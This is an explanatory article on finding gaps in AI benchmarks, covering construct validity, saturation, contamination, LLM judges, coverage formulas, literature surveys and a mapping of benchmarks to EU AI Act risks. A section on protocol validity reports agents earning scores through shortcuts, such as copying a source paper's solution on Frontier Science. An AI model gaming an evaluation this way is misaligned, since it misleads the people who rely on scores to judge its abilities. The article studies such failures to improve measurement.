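# Finding Gaps in AI Benchmarks and Supporting the Design of New Ones

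## What a benchmark is and what counts as a gap

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare AI systems. Developers publish benchmark scores when they release a model. Regulators also use benchmarks, and *BetterBench* (2024), an assessment of benchmark quality, cites the European Union's AI Act as an example. Researchers built most benchmarks separately, for their own purposes, and nobody planned the collection as a whole. People who study benchmark gaps try to find which abilities and dangers the collection misses, which omissions matter most, and how to make good tests for them.

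The definition in *BetterBench* also requires that a community of researchers adopt the dataset and metric as a shared way of comparing methods. This affects any search for gaps, because a test in an online repository may appear to fill a gap even though no developer ever reports a score on it.

### The parts of a benchmark

SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 to measure how well models fix software, has all the usual parts of a benchmark. It has 500 items, where an item is one question or task. Each item is based on a real problem that programmers reported and later fixed in an open-source Python project. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the procedure. The model receives the text of the report and the code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to solve the problem. The environment is the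 old code and the software needed to run it. The verifier, which decides whether the model did the task, consists of two sets of tests that the model never sees. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the fault is fixed. Tests in the second set pass both before and after the fix, and catch changes that break something else. An item counts as solved only if every test passes. The metric, which is the rule for combining the 500 results into one number, is the share of items solved.

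A simple benchmark such as MMLU, a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions at college level, has no environment, and its verifier only compares the chosen letter with the answer key. An agentic benchmark, where the model acts over many steps with tools, can go wrong in more ways. Some tests in the original SWE-bench could fail merely because of the operating system or the version of Python. In their guidance on testing agents, engineers at Anthropic describe running several trials of each task because a model's output varies between runs. They also describe a model that "failed" an evaluation as written although it had found a better solution for the user.

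### From a score to a claim

The observation that a model solved 80% of a benchmark's 500 items might be used to support the claim that it can repair software. That claim is about a construct, which is the ability, tendency or risk that the benchmark's designers want to measure. The inference assumes that the items resemble the rest of the work, that the verifier's results are correct, and that the model solved the items through the ability in question rather than through memory or some quirk of the format. Construct validity is the degree to which a score reflects the construct.

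*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2022) compares the best-known general benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street book. The museum is supposed to show everything in the world in a finite number of rooms, and its last door, labeled "Everything Else", leads outside. The paper objects to treating these benchmarks as general because any dataset is specific and finite. A score on one cannot represent "language understanding" as a whole, though the dataset may be useful for narrower purposes.

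OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified concerns the verifier. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. At least six experienced engineers examined each of 138 items that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. In 59.4% of these items, they found faults serious enough to make the item extremely difficult or impossible, even for a very capable solver. That is 82 items, or about 16% of the benchmark. In one of them, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name is not in the task description, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails. If no honest solution could pass the faulty items, the practical ceiling would be about 84%, only a little above the best score.

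### Saturation, contamination and LLM judges

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer distinguishes between them. In *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026), the research group Epoch AI already describes one prominent measure as saturated, the evaluator METR's estimate of how long a task AI systems can complete. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that frontier models were outpacing the available cybersecurity benchmarks.

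Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They require two things of a saturated benchmark: the top models' scores are statistically alike, and those scores lie near the highest level the benchmark allows. Where only the first holds, they speak of stagnation, which better models may end. Their measure starts from the standard error of a score $s$ on $n$ items:

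$$SE(s) \approx \sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n^{\alpha}}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this is the textbook formula. They use $\alpha = 0.5$ so that very large benchmarks do not dominate the results. They then divide the score difference between the first- and fifth-ranked models by its standard error to get $R$. The index is $e^{-R^2}$, which approaches 1 as the top models' scores get closer together.

The band a benchmark falls in depends heavily on $\alpha$. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items, the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88%. The index is about 0.84 ("high") with $\alpha = 0.5$ but about 0.03 ("low") with $\alpha = 1$. In the study's own check, only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same band when $\alpha$ changed between these values, although their order barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The order is therefore much less sensitive to $\alpha$ than the count of 29. The index also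 takes the best observed score as the ceiling, so it can't be used to distinguish a saturated benchmark from a stagnant one.

A saturated benchmark is not always a problem. Models now read the handwritten digits in MNIST, an early image benchmark, with about 99.87% accuracy, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes it as essentially solved. If the benchmark is valid, models have the ability it was meant to measure, and no further work is needed. Saturation becomes a problem when the ability extends beyond the benchmark's hardest items, as it surely does in hacking. The benchmark then still appears to cover the ability but no longer gives any information about the models people worry about.

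Contamination is the presence of test items or answers in a model's training data. For the same audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each SWE-bench Verified item over up to 15 turns. When given only an item's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the task description and the exact fix, including the line numbers. All the frontier models tested could do something similar for at least some items. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 items were in each model's training data, so the size of the effect on scores is unclear.

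An LLM judge is a language model that labels items or grades answers. That contamination check used one to rate how much each reply gave away. A larger example is OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit of the 731 public items of SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor. An automated filter flagged 286 suspect items. AI agents investigated these, and a researcher made the final decision, classing 200 as broken. A review by human engineers, five to an item, classed 249 as broken. Both reviews found the same broad kinds of fault, but the agents missed many cases where the tests were too lax. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents in 4.1%. Both reviews covered only the flagged items, so OpenAI's overall estimate that about 30% of the items are broken could well be too low.

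### Four things called gaps

An **untested construct** is one for which nobody has built a benchmark. One candidate, from Epoch AI, is whether AI can talk a less-skilled technician through repairing a broken factory machine. Calling a construct untested is always a little risky, because the claim depends on how thoroughly someone searched for existing benchmarks.

A **thinly tested construct** has items, but too few to support a conclusion. If a model passes half of them, the standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 81% with 10 items, 40% to 60% with 100, and 47% to 53% with 1,000.

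Some constructs are **tested in name only**. The benchmark is named after the construct and may have thousands of items, but its score reflects something else. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of multiple-choice questions that models can answer by using shortcuts. *Measuring what matters* (Bean, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) found few rigorous evaluations among 445 benchmarks.

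A **model gap** is something that a benchmark tests properly but models do badly. EBR-bench, from Epoch AI, has a model play a long strategic board game repeatedly to see whether it improves with practice. So far models have shown little or no improvement. The remedy is a better model, because the benchmark already tests this ability properly. Only untested, thinly tested and nominally tested constructs are gaps in benchmarks.

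People easily confuse model gaps with benchmark gaps, because a low score looks the same whatever its cause. The failures on SWE-bench Verified looked like a model gap until engineers read the tests and found flaws in them. Both kinds of gap can occur in the same subject. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. That is a model gap, and it was found because somebody had written questions about Ethiopia. They also note that benchmarks lean heavily towards English, which is a benchmark gap that hides an unknown number of model gaps.

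### Measuring coverage

To put a number on what is missing, researchers need a reference list: a list of risks, abilities or work tasks against which they compare the benchmarks. Coverage is then the share of the list that at least a stated number of items tests:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{entries with at least } k \text{ items}}{\text{all entries on the list}}$$

An invented example shows how much the result depends on choices. It covers five risks and three benchmarks, and each table cell gives the number of items for one risk in one benchmark.

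| Risk | Benchmark A | Benchmark B | Benchmark C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 60 | 5 | 0 |
| Leaks of personal data | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Dangerous medical advice | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| Manipulation of users | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Sabotage of code | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Someone who knows only of benchmarks A and B finds 80% coverage if one item is enough ($k = 1$), 60% if ten are required, and 20% if fifty are. If they then learn of benchmark C and include it, coverage at $k = 10$ rises from 60% to 80%, even though nobody has written new items.

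Coverage depends just as much on how finely the list is divided. In the example of A and B with $k = 10$, splitting "fraud" into phishing (60 items), fake shops (5), romance scams (0) and investment scams (0) gives a list of eight entries, three of them covered, so coverage falls to 38%. Merging the original five entries into "misuse", which takes the fraud items, and "malfunction", which takes the rest, raises coverage to 100%. A coverage figure therefore means very little without its $k$, its set of benchmarks and its list.

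Even with all three stated, the formula detects only constructs that are untested or thinly tested. It counts useless items the same as any others. OpenAI estimates that about three in ten items in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. At that rate, only about eight of the twelve items on personal data would be sound. That is below the threshold of ten, so counting only sound items would lower coverage from 60% to 40%. The count also depends on who decides whether an item is "about" fraud, and when there are thousands of items, an LLM judge often makes that decision.

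### Why gaps matter

Bengio and colleagues write in the *International AI Safety Report*, to which more than 100 experts contributed, that no widely accepted taxonomy of capabilities exists, so policymakers have to piece together a picture from benchmarks and other sources. This means the formula has no widely agreed denominator. The report's own scope has also changed between editions. The first, in 2025, also covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, which the 2026 edition leaves out to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Anyone using the report as a reference list would have got a different coverage figure each year from the same benchmarks.

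The paper also describes an "evaluation gap" between how models perform in tests before release and how they behave in the world. This is broader than a gap in benchmarks. Part of it comes from tests that don't measure what they are meant to, and part from failures that no tester foresaw. Better coverage could help with both. But scores are also poor predictors of behaviour in real use. In one study the paper cites, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

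Benchmark scores correlate strongly with each other, even across different subjects, and Epoch AI combines them into a single index of capability. If one number predicts most of the others, a missing benchmark might matter little, which is a fair objection to looking for gaps. Epoch AI offers two possible explanations for the correlation. Models may have some underlying general ability, or companies may work on every tested subject at once. If the second is right, we can't assume the correlation holds for subjects that nobody tests. The correlation also concerns what models can do, while the warm models in the study above differed in how they tended to behave.

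Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports a more basic complaint from the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who thinks benchmarks are fundamentally broken, though not beyond repair. His essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Statistical theory required researchers to lock test data away, but they put it on the internet and competed over it for years. The rankings held up, even though this should have made the results worthless. Models came out in largely the same order on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, as on the much larger ImageNet, and in the same order again on a dataset built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. The accuracy figures did not carry over. This is a problem for anyone worried about gaps, because answering "can this model help with a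 cyberattack?" requires knowing how capable the model is, and Hardt's evidence only supports using benchmarks to rank models.

He thinks even the order of models is now unreliable. Nobody outside the companies knows what a model was trained on, so a weaker model may have had more training specific to the test. He proposes training every model on the same task-specific data before comparing them. LLM judges favour their own output, and when the new model is at least as good as the judge, the best statistical correction helps no more than doubling the number of human labels. The more diverse the tasks combined into one ranking, the more that ranking shifts for irrelevant reasons, such as the addition of a weak model. Filling a gap by adding tasks to a composite score may therefore make that score less stable. Reporting the new construct separately avoids this problem.

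### The order of work

Researchers start by listing existing benchmarks and what their items test. They then compare this inventory, usually with a reference list such as a catalogue of risks or O\*NET, the US government database that breaks occupations into tasks and work activities. Next they rank the gaps, because the formula gives every entry equal weight and no budget is large enough to fill them all. To design a benchmark, they define the construct and decide what would count as evidence of it. They then construct the items, the environment and the verifier, and validate the benchmark by checking whether its scores reflect the construct.

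The later stages are harder than they may sound. Lambert (2026) observes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that the field has a much clearer idea of how to raise scores than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. On SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the best models went from solving 23.3% of the public items to 80.3% in only eight months. OpenAI had recommended it in February 2026 as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation in July, after the audit.

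## Surveys of existing benchmarks and abilities tested in name only

To learn what benchmarks miss, researchers first have to find out which ones exist and what each tests. Many do this with a systematic review, in which they search the literature by fixed rules and answer the same questions about every paper they keep. The review by Bean and colleagues is a good one to examine closely because they published their search terms, their questions and how often two readers gave the same answer.

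### How a systematic review works

Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, up to 2024. They kept the 2,189 with "benchmark" and either "LLM" or "language model" in the title or abstract. Many of these only reported scores on other people's benchmarks, so the team set inclusion rules. A paper had to concern what language models can do rather than, say, how fast they run, report results from an actual test, need nothing beyond text and images, and introduce a new benchmark or substantially change an old one. GPT-4o mini screened the papers first, which left 522. The 29 expert reviewers then applied the rules by hand and kept 445.

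The team checked the automatic step by sorting 50 random papers themselves. The model had kept eight of the nine papers they would have kept, a recall of 89%, but with only nine papers the true figure could be anywhere from about 57% to 98%. The review would be missing around 55 benchmarks at 89% recall and well over 300 at 57%.

Bean and colleagues used a codebook, a list of questions about each paper's phenomenon (their word for the construct), task, metric and claims. For GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer the problems, and the metric is whether each answer exactly matches the key. One reviewer answered the codebook's questions for each paper, a second sorted those answers into standard categories, and the first checked the result.

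Many of these questions call for judgement, so it matters who answers them. For *Beyond Surface Metrics* (2026), a single investigator coded 944 benchmark tasks against 18 criteria. Scripts confirmed that every quotation offered as evidence appeared in the task description. But the investigator could still have filed a quotation under the wrong criterion, and no second reader checked the coding.

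Bean and colleagues had two reviewers code the same random sample of 46 papers. Raw agreement is a flattering measure, since two people who guess at a yes/no question will agree half the time. The team therefore used the Brennan–Prediger kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}$$

Here $P$ is the share of papers on which the readers agreed and $k$ is the number of possible answers. Guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1. The mean over 30 questions was 0.524, which the team describes as moderate.

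### What the reviewers found in 445 benchmarks

The mean hides a very wide range. The table sets some of the main findings beside the kappa for the same question.

| Question | Finding | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Do the claims fit the paper's own definition? | 435 yes, 18 no | 0.85 |
| Does the paper give a human baseline? | 32.4% yes | 0.61 |
| Do people widely agree on the definition? | 52.2% of definitions | 0.32 |
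| Do the authors give evidence of validity? | 53.4% yes | 0.31 |
| Does the paper compare results with similar benchmarks? | 35.2% yes | 0.22 |
| How realistic is the task? | under 10% use complete real-world tasks | 0.15 |
| How did the authors choose the items? | 39.3% at least partly by convenience | 0.12 |
| Does the paper define what it measures? | 78.2% yes | 0.07 |

Agreement was mostly among the lowest on the questions that matter most for construct validity. The two readers agreed 54% of the time on whether a paper defines its phenomenon. Two people who each said "yes" at random 78% of the time would agree on about 66% of papers. So we can't rely much on the figure of 78.2%, or on the figures for sampling and realism. The disagreement about definitions means either that the codebook was unclear on this point or that many papers describe their construct so loosely that experts can't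 tell whether they have defined it.

The top row is less reassuring than it looks, because a paper with a loose definition can easily make claims that fit it. Only 23 papers (about 5%) compared their results with a more realistic setting, according to the counts in Bean and colleagues' codebook. The 31.2% they report for this comparison also includes benchmarks that the reviewers considered realistic in themselves.

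Reasoning was the most common subject (18.5% of benchmarks), followed by alignment (8.1%) and code generation (5.7%). Of the benchmarks, 42.6% reused items from earlier ones, and 31.2% included items generated by language models. Exact matching contributed to the score in 81.3% of benchmarks, and LLM judges in 17.1%. Only 16.0% of papers used error estimates or statistical tests to compare models, so most published rankings came with no indication of whether the differences were larger than noise.

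The review ends with eight recommendations, which the team tries out on GSM8K:

1. Define the phenomenon and measure its parts separately. GSM8K's authors say that its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but they don't separate the two.
2. Measure only the phenomenon. Slips in arithmetic can spoil sound reasoning. The authors gave their own model a calculator but did not build one into the benchmark.
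3. Make the items representative. The writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions to test whether phrasing matters.
4. Acknowledge the limits of reused data. This doesn't arise, because the authors commissioned new problems.
5. Prepare for contamination. Bean and colleagues would add a hidden set of items and a unique marker string that makes leaked copies easy to find. Models do noticeably worse on newly written questions of the same kind.
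6. Use statistics to compare models. The authors report standard deviations over several runs.
7. Analyse the errors. They did not, although other researchers later did so and used the results to improve models.
8. Justify the benchmark's validity. The authors explain how it improves on earlier sets of problems, but not how school maths relates to logical reasoning in general.

GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school maths but a doubtful test of "logical reasoning". A survey could therefore be right to list its items as covering grade-school maths but wrong to list them as covering logical reasoning.

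### Larger and newer maps

*What Do We Expect from LLMs?* (Wang, 2026) maps papers posted on the preprint server arXiv between January 2022 and August 2026. It found 14,767 papers that introduce or update a benchmark, of which 11,011 date from 2025 or 2026, after Bean and colleagues' corpus ends. A simple classifier ranked 1.15 million papers using their titles, abstracts and subjects, and the language model GLM-5.3-Flash screened the abstracts of roughly the top 15%. The model then read the full text of about 16,000 papers and coded seven features of each benchmark: the kind of system it tests, the subject, the set-up, the media, the origin of the material, the scoring and the language.

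| Share of papers with this feature | January–August 2024 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests agents | 9.0% | 28.3% |
| Interaction with feedback | 9.5% | 28.2% |
| Fixed set of tasks | 95.7% | 95.0% |
| Material partly written by a model | 49.5% | 51.3% |
| Scoring against reference answers | 72.6% | 59.6% |
| Scoring by running code or checking the environment | 16.9% | 28.4% |
| Scoring by LLM judges | 25.8% | 40.3% |
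| Scoring by people | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| English only | 79.4% | 82.5% |

The number of papers grew especially fast in some subjects. Between the same two periods, papers with cybersecurity tests rose from 51 to 388, and those on healthcare and biomedicine from 174 to 736. Education still had only 149 papers in 2026.

One might guess that LLM judges spread because agents did, since an agent's work is often hard to grade by matching answers. Wang tests this with a standard decomposition. If $w_g$ is the share of papers in group $g$ (agent or non-agent) and $r_g$ is the share of that group using LLM judges, the overall change is

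$$\Delta R = \sum_g \Delta w_g\,\bar{r}_g + \sum_g \bar{w}_g\,\Delta r_g$$

where a bar means the average of the two years. The first sum is the effect of having more agent papers, and comes to 0.56 percentage points. The second is the change within each group, and comes to 13.95 points. So researchers turned to LLM judges for all kinds of benchmark, and the growth in agents explains almost none of the increase.

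The map's accuracy is only partly known. Wang checked 100 of the included papers by hand and found that 99 belonged there, but did not measure how accurately the model had coded the seven features, so the error rate for those labels is unknown. If 5% of them were wrong in each period, the large increases would still hold, but the small changes, such as the one in English-only tests, would not. Wang also checked 200 of the 980,323 papers that the classifier had rejected and found none that belonged in the collection. That result is roughly compatible with up to 1.5% of the rejected papers belonging there, which would be about 14,700 papers, or as many as Wang found altogether. The true number is probably much smaller, but a sample of 200 can't establish that.

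Ni, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks*, describe 283 benchmarks in far more detail. They sort them into tests of general capabilities (language, knowledge and reasoning), tests for particular fields such as law or chemistry, and tests with particular targets such as safety or agents. They name three main problems: contamination inflates scores, cultural and linguistic bias makes comparisons unfair, and too few benchmarks test whether the process behind an answer is sound or how well a model performs in a changing environment. Most safety benchmarks, for example, are fixed lists of prompts, and few simulate an attacker who adapts. For engineering, they call for tests of whole projects, from requirements to maintenance, and of people working with AI.

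Their tables are useful for spotting thinly covered areas. They list ten benchmarks for electrical, mechanical, aerospace and related kinds of engineering, and seven of these had no citations. Some were probably just new, but *BetterBench* defines a benchmark as a test that a community has adopted, and the seven hardly met that definition yet.

The survey has no methods section, however, so if a topic is missing, a reader can't tell whether nobody has built a benchmark for it or Ni and colleagues chose to leave it out. The item counts also need checking. Their table lists SimpleSafetyTests as having 3,000 items, but their text describes it as 100 prompts on five kinds of serious harm, so coverage calculated from the table could be wrong by a factor of thirty.

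### What the critics agree on

Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the shortcomings of benchmarks. They group the complaints under nine headings:

- poor collection and documentation of data
- weak construct validity
- neglect of social context
- narrow scope
- commercial pressure
- gaming of scores
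- benchmarks that become standards through citation and habit
- saturation
- dangers that nobody has foreseen

Critics from fields as far apart as cybersecurity and ethnography make these complaints, which is some evidence that the problems are real, though weaker evidence than 110 independent opinions would be. The team began with the paper by Raji and colleagues, followed its references and the later work that cited it, and repeated this for each relevant paper. This works well for finding criticism in fields with different vocabularies, but it also favours people who read and agree with one another. The team left out papers that present new benchmarks, whose authors might have defended the practice.

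Surveys that used other methods also support some of the complaints. Eriksson and colleagues, Ni and colleagues, and Wang all find a heavy concentration on English. The complaint that benchmarks are static fitted the literature up to 2024 but is less accurate now, since more than a quarter of the 2026 papers in Wang's survey include interaction.

### Who checks the judges

None of these surveys measured how well researchers check their LLM judges. Wang recorded whether a judge contributed to the score, but not whether anyone had compared its scores with human ones. In 1,252 of the papers, or 8.5%, models wrote some of the material and LLM judges were the only scorers. These judges may share blind spots with the models that wrote the material, since Wang cites experiments in which judges favoured models trained on data from a model related to the judge. Wang's coding does not show whether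 the writer and the judge were the same model.

A survey could record how each study checked its LLM judge against human raters. The codebook for *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (2026), a meta-analysis of research on text generation, includes questions on whether authors made this comparison, how many raters they used, and whether they compared all the items or only some. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) reports a median of two human evaluators per study, and at least a quarter of the studies had none. Its largest concern is that researchers seldom test judges for bias, since a biased judge can give consistent but wrong scores.

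When researchers check an LLM judge against people, the judge's agreement with them should be compared with how well the people agree with each other. For *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts labelled answers that LLM judges had also labelled. On whether a model had merely remembered a law, the judge agreed with the experts' combined label at a kappa of 0.77, and pairs of experts agreed with each other at 0.62 to 0.88, so the judge was about as good as another expert. The judge in *PAST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personal agents, did worse by this comparison. Two of its authors scored 48 samples without seeing the judge's scores, and they came within 0.25 of each other on 97.9% of them. The judge came that close to their average on only 68.8%. A survey that recorded only whether humans had validated the judge would give both benchmarks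 the same entry.

### How a tested ability can remain untested

The simplest way for a benchmark to test an ability in name only is to define that ability vaguely. Eriksson and colleagues describe an analysis of four benchmarks for bias in language models, which found that the benchmarks left terms such as "stereotype" and "offensive language" unspecified. It is therefore unclear what a high score on them means.

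The newest coding benchmarks have a milder form of the same problem. In *Construct Validity of Coding Benchmarks for LLM-based Agentic Coding Tools*, Berndt, Ralph and colleagues (2026) examined the nine benchmarks in the reports on GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. One had too little documentation to analyse. Of the other eight, only two had an explicit statement of what they measure, and one of the researchers had to infer the rest from the tasks. The researcher inferred that SWE-Bench Pro measures "software development capability", but its tasks only require an agent to change code until tests pass. Passing is fair evidence about writing code, but it doesn't establish that the agent can work out what a customer needs, design a system or review a colleague's work. A coverage table with "software engineering" as a single entry would show all of these abilities as tested.

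Convenience samples cause problems even when the ability being tested is clearly defined. Researchers often reuse AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that are easy to handle on paper, so, as Bean and colleagues point out, a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger ones. Eriksson and colleagues give a medical example. An image model that scored very highly at recognising collapsed lungs in X-rays was actually recognising the chest drains used to treat them, which appeared in most of the positive images. When researchers removed the images showing drains from the training data, performance fell by more than 20%. The researchers had good reason to think they were testing diagnosis, so a survey that relied on their description would not have revealed the problem.

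Agents can also earn the score by another route. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, introduce the idea of protocol validity: a score supports a claim about an ability only if an agent needs that ability to get the score. They describe the protocol of a benchmark as

$$\mathcal{P} = \{E, I, S, V\}$$

$E$ is the environment in which the agent acts. $I$ is the flow of information, including the files the agent can open and the feedback it receives. $S$ is the scoring rule. $V$ is verification, meaning evidence that the agent earned its credit in the intended way. A program that only checks whether the task was done belongs to $S$, so many benchmarks have a verifier in the usual sense but no $V$.

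A failure has three steps. The protocol exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and people then take the score as evidence of the intended ability. If an agent opens a file of answers but makes no use of it, the score is still sound. If a faulty scoring program gives full marks to an empty submission, the score is misleading even though the agent did nothing clever. Where a fair comparison exists, Shao and colleagues measure the damage as

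$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}$$

which is the score with the shortcut minus the score without it.

They examined records of 2,385 runs on 15 agent benchmarks. An LLM judge looked for each of the three steps and had to cite evidence, and a further check confirmed that the evidence was in the records. The rate was highest on Frontier Science, which OpenAI published in 2025. The judge found a shortcut that had affected the score in 331 of its 494 successful runs (67%). Usually the agent had found the scientific paper behind the question and copied its solution. On AutoLab the figure was 24 of 36 (67%). No other benchmark exceeded 22%, and several had no cases at all. For five benchmarks, the team had preselected suspicious runs, so the rates for those five don't describe the benchmarks as a whole.

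People also labelled 53 of the Frontier Science runs. The judge flagged 29 of the 38 cases of copying and 2 of the 12 honest solutions, so its count is more likely to be too low than too high. There is less evidence on the size of the effect, because Shao and colleagues had a usable comparison in only five cases. The gaps ranged from 0.447 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest came from an empty submission that received full credit. The smallest, for Frontier Science, equals the difference between the average score of runs that closely followed the source paper (0.850) and the average of the other runs (0.403). If that is how they obtained it, some of the gap may reflect other differences between the runs.

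The benchmark was meant to test independent derivation, and most of the successful runs gave no evidence of it, although finding the right paper is also a valuable skill in a research assistant. Shao and colleagues add that a stronger agent may discover a shortcut that earlier agents missed. A benchmark can therefore stop testing an ability even if no one changes it, which would make earlier surveys of what it tests out of date.

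### What surveys leave out

All nine of the coding benchmarks that Berndt and colleagues studied date from 2025 or 2026. The review by Bean and colleagues, published in November 2025, includes none of them because its corpus ends in 2024. Updating the same search could add only the four that appeared in the main proceedings of the conferences it covers. Of the other five, two were published only as blog posts, one as a preprint, one at a workshop and one at another conference. Three leading companies used these benchmarks to report results for their newest models, so a review limited to major conferences would miss many of the benchmarks that currently matter most.

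Private tests are even harder to survey. *Thomson* (2026) describes a model whose developers built 20 internal benchmarks with more than 11,000 expert-selected items, partly to avoid the contamination and saturation that make public ones less useful. The report lists these benchmarks, so a reviewer can learn that they exist but can't check from the descriptions whether the items are sound. Other developers may not publish even that much. Some apparent gaps in legal testing, for instance, could therefore be gaps only in public testing.

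Even a complete and current list of benchmarks would not show how good the tests and the reported scores are. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that collects published results, has 213 results for GPT-5 on 118 benchmarks. 95% of these results are missing the temperature, which controls how much the model's answers vary, the limit on answer length, or both. Both are basic settings needed to repeat the test. Three organisations report GPT-5's score on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, with figures ranging from 84.7% to 98.9%.

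## Comparing benchmarks with lists of AI risks

Regulations are a natural source of reference lists of AI risks, since developers must comply with them whether or not the lists are good. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) takes its list from the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act. The Code sets out what developers of the most powerful general-purpose models should do about "systemic risks".

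The list has 22 entries: 13 capabilities (things a model can do, such as helping with a cyberattack) and 9 propensities (things it tends to do, such as making up facts). The Code also discusses how a product's design and users affect what happens, but Prandi and colleagues did not look for questions on this.

### How Bench-2-CoP works

Prandi and colleagues used public documentation from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to list 23 benchmarks that these companies use. They left out tests of pure coding and mathematics and chose five benchmarks whose questions might relate to the Code's list: MMLU, BBQ (on social bias), CommonsenseQA, BIG-Bench Hard (on reasoning) and TruthfulQA (on common misconceptions). They added Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard expert questions, to see whether a newer benchmark does better. The six benchmarks have 194,955 questions in total.

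Experts in AI safety, ethics and regulation then labelled 597 of these questions by hand, marking which entries on the list each question tests. The number of questions from each benchmark was roughly proportional to its size, with a minimum of 30. Three language models labelled the same questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the experts, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, so the team used it as the LLM judge for the whole corpus. The table shows how many questions it assigned to each entry, with propensities in italics.

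| Questions | Entries on the list |
|---|---|
| Over 10,000 | *hallucination* (104,640), *discriminatory bias* (56,249), *unreliable performance* (36,258) |
| 1,000–10,000 | handling several media (9,502), *harmful use of capabilities* (1,857), *lawlessness* (1,353) |
| 100–999 | long-range planning (851), *misalignment with human intent or values* (813), manipulation (642), control of physical systems (277), tool use (191), learning new tasks (169) |
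| 1–99 | cyberattacks (31), chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats (17), *power-seeking* (15), reasoning about itself (11), autonomy (5) |
| None | evading human oversight, self-replication or self-improvement, automated AI research, *collusion with other AI systems*, *conflict with other AI systems* |

The six benchmarks cover 77% of the list if the coverage formula requires only one question, 55% if it requires 100 and 27% if it requires 1,000.

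Prandi and colleagues give two sets of percentages. Of all questions in the corpus, 53.7% are labelled as hallucination and 28.9% as bias. MMLU and BBQ are so large that they dominate these figures, so the team also calculated the percentages for each benchmark separately and averaged them across the six. These averages are 61.6% for hallucination, 31.2% for unreliable performance and 17.2% for bias. The percentages can add up to more than 100 because a question can have several labels.

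### Problems with the labels

The kappas are weak evidence of how well the judge recognises questions about rare entries, such as autonomy or biological weapons. If the judge's counts are right, a sample drawn this way for the experts to label would contain, on average, less than one question from the five entries in the "1–99" row combined. The zeros are still believable, because it's hard to see how an exam question could test whether a model evades oversight.

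Some of the large numbers are less believable. The judge labeled 9,502 questions as testing the ability to handle several media, but most come from MMLU, which is entirely text. Prandi and colleagues point out that these questions only describe a diagram or other visual material in words. They also note that most of the hallucination labels belong to ordinary MMLU questions, where the judge counted any wrong factual answer as a hallucination. TruthfulQA, which was designed to elicit falsehoods, contributes only 738 of these labels.

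The labels for Humanity's Last Exam look wrong. The judge labeled 1,852 of its questions as testing a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, but gave that label to no questions in the other five benchmarks. It also assigned exactly 1,852 of the exam's questions to hallucination and 1,855 to unreliable performance. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the benchmark gives harmful use a very high priority, but it is more likely that the judge attached the same set of labels to most of these academic questions. The sample that people checked included only 30 of them.

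Another problem is that about 56% of the corpus seems to be training material, which developers don't use for the scores they report. MMLU's public release contains 14,042 test questions, 1,531 validation questions, 285 examples and 99,842 "auxiliary training" questions from other datasets. Together they add up to exactly the 115,700 MMLU questions in the corpus. Likewise, the corpus has 10,962 questions from CommonsenseQA, which matches the sum of that dataset's 9,741 training and 1,221 validation questions. Removing the training material would leave any zeros unchanged, but it could considerably change the percentages for hallucination and reliability.

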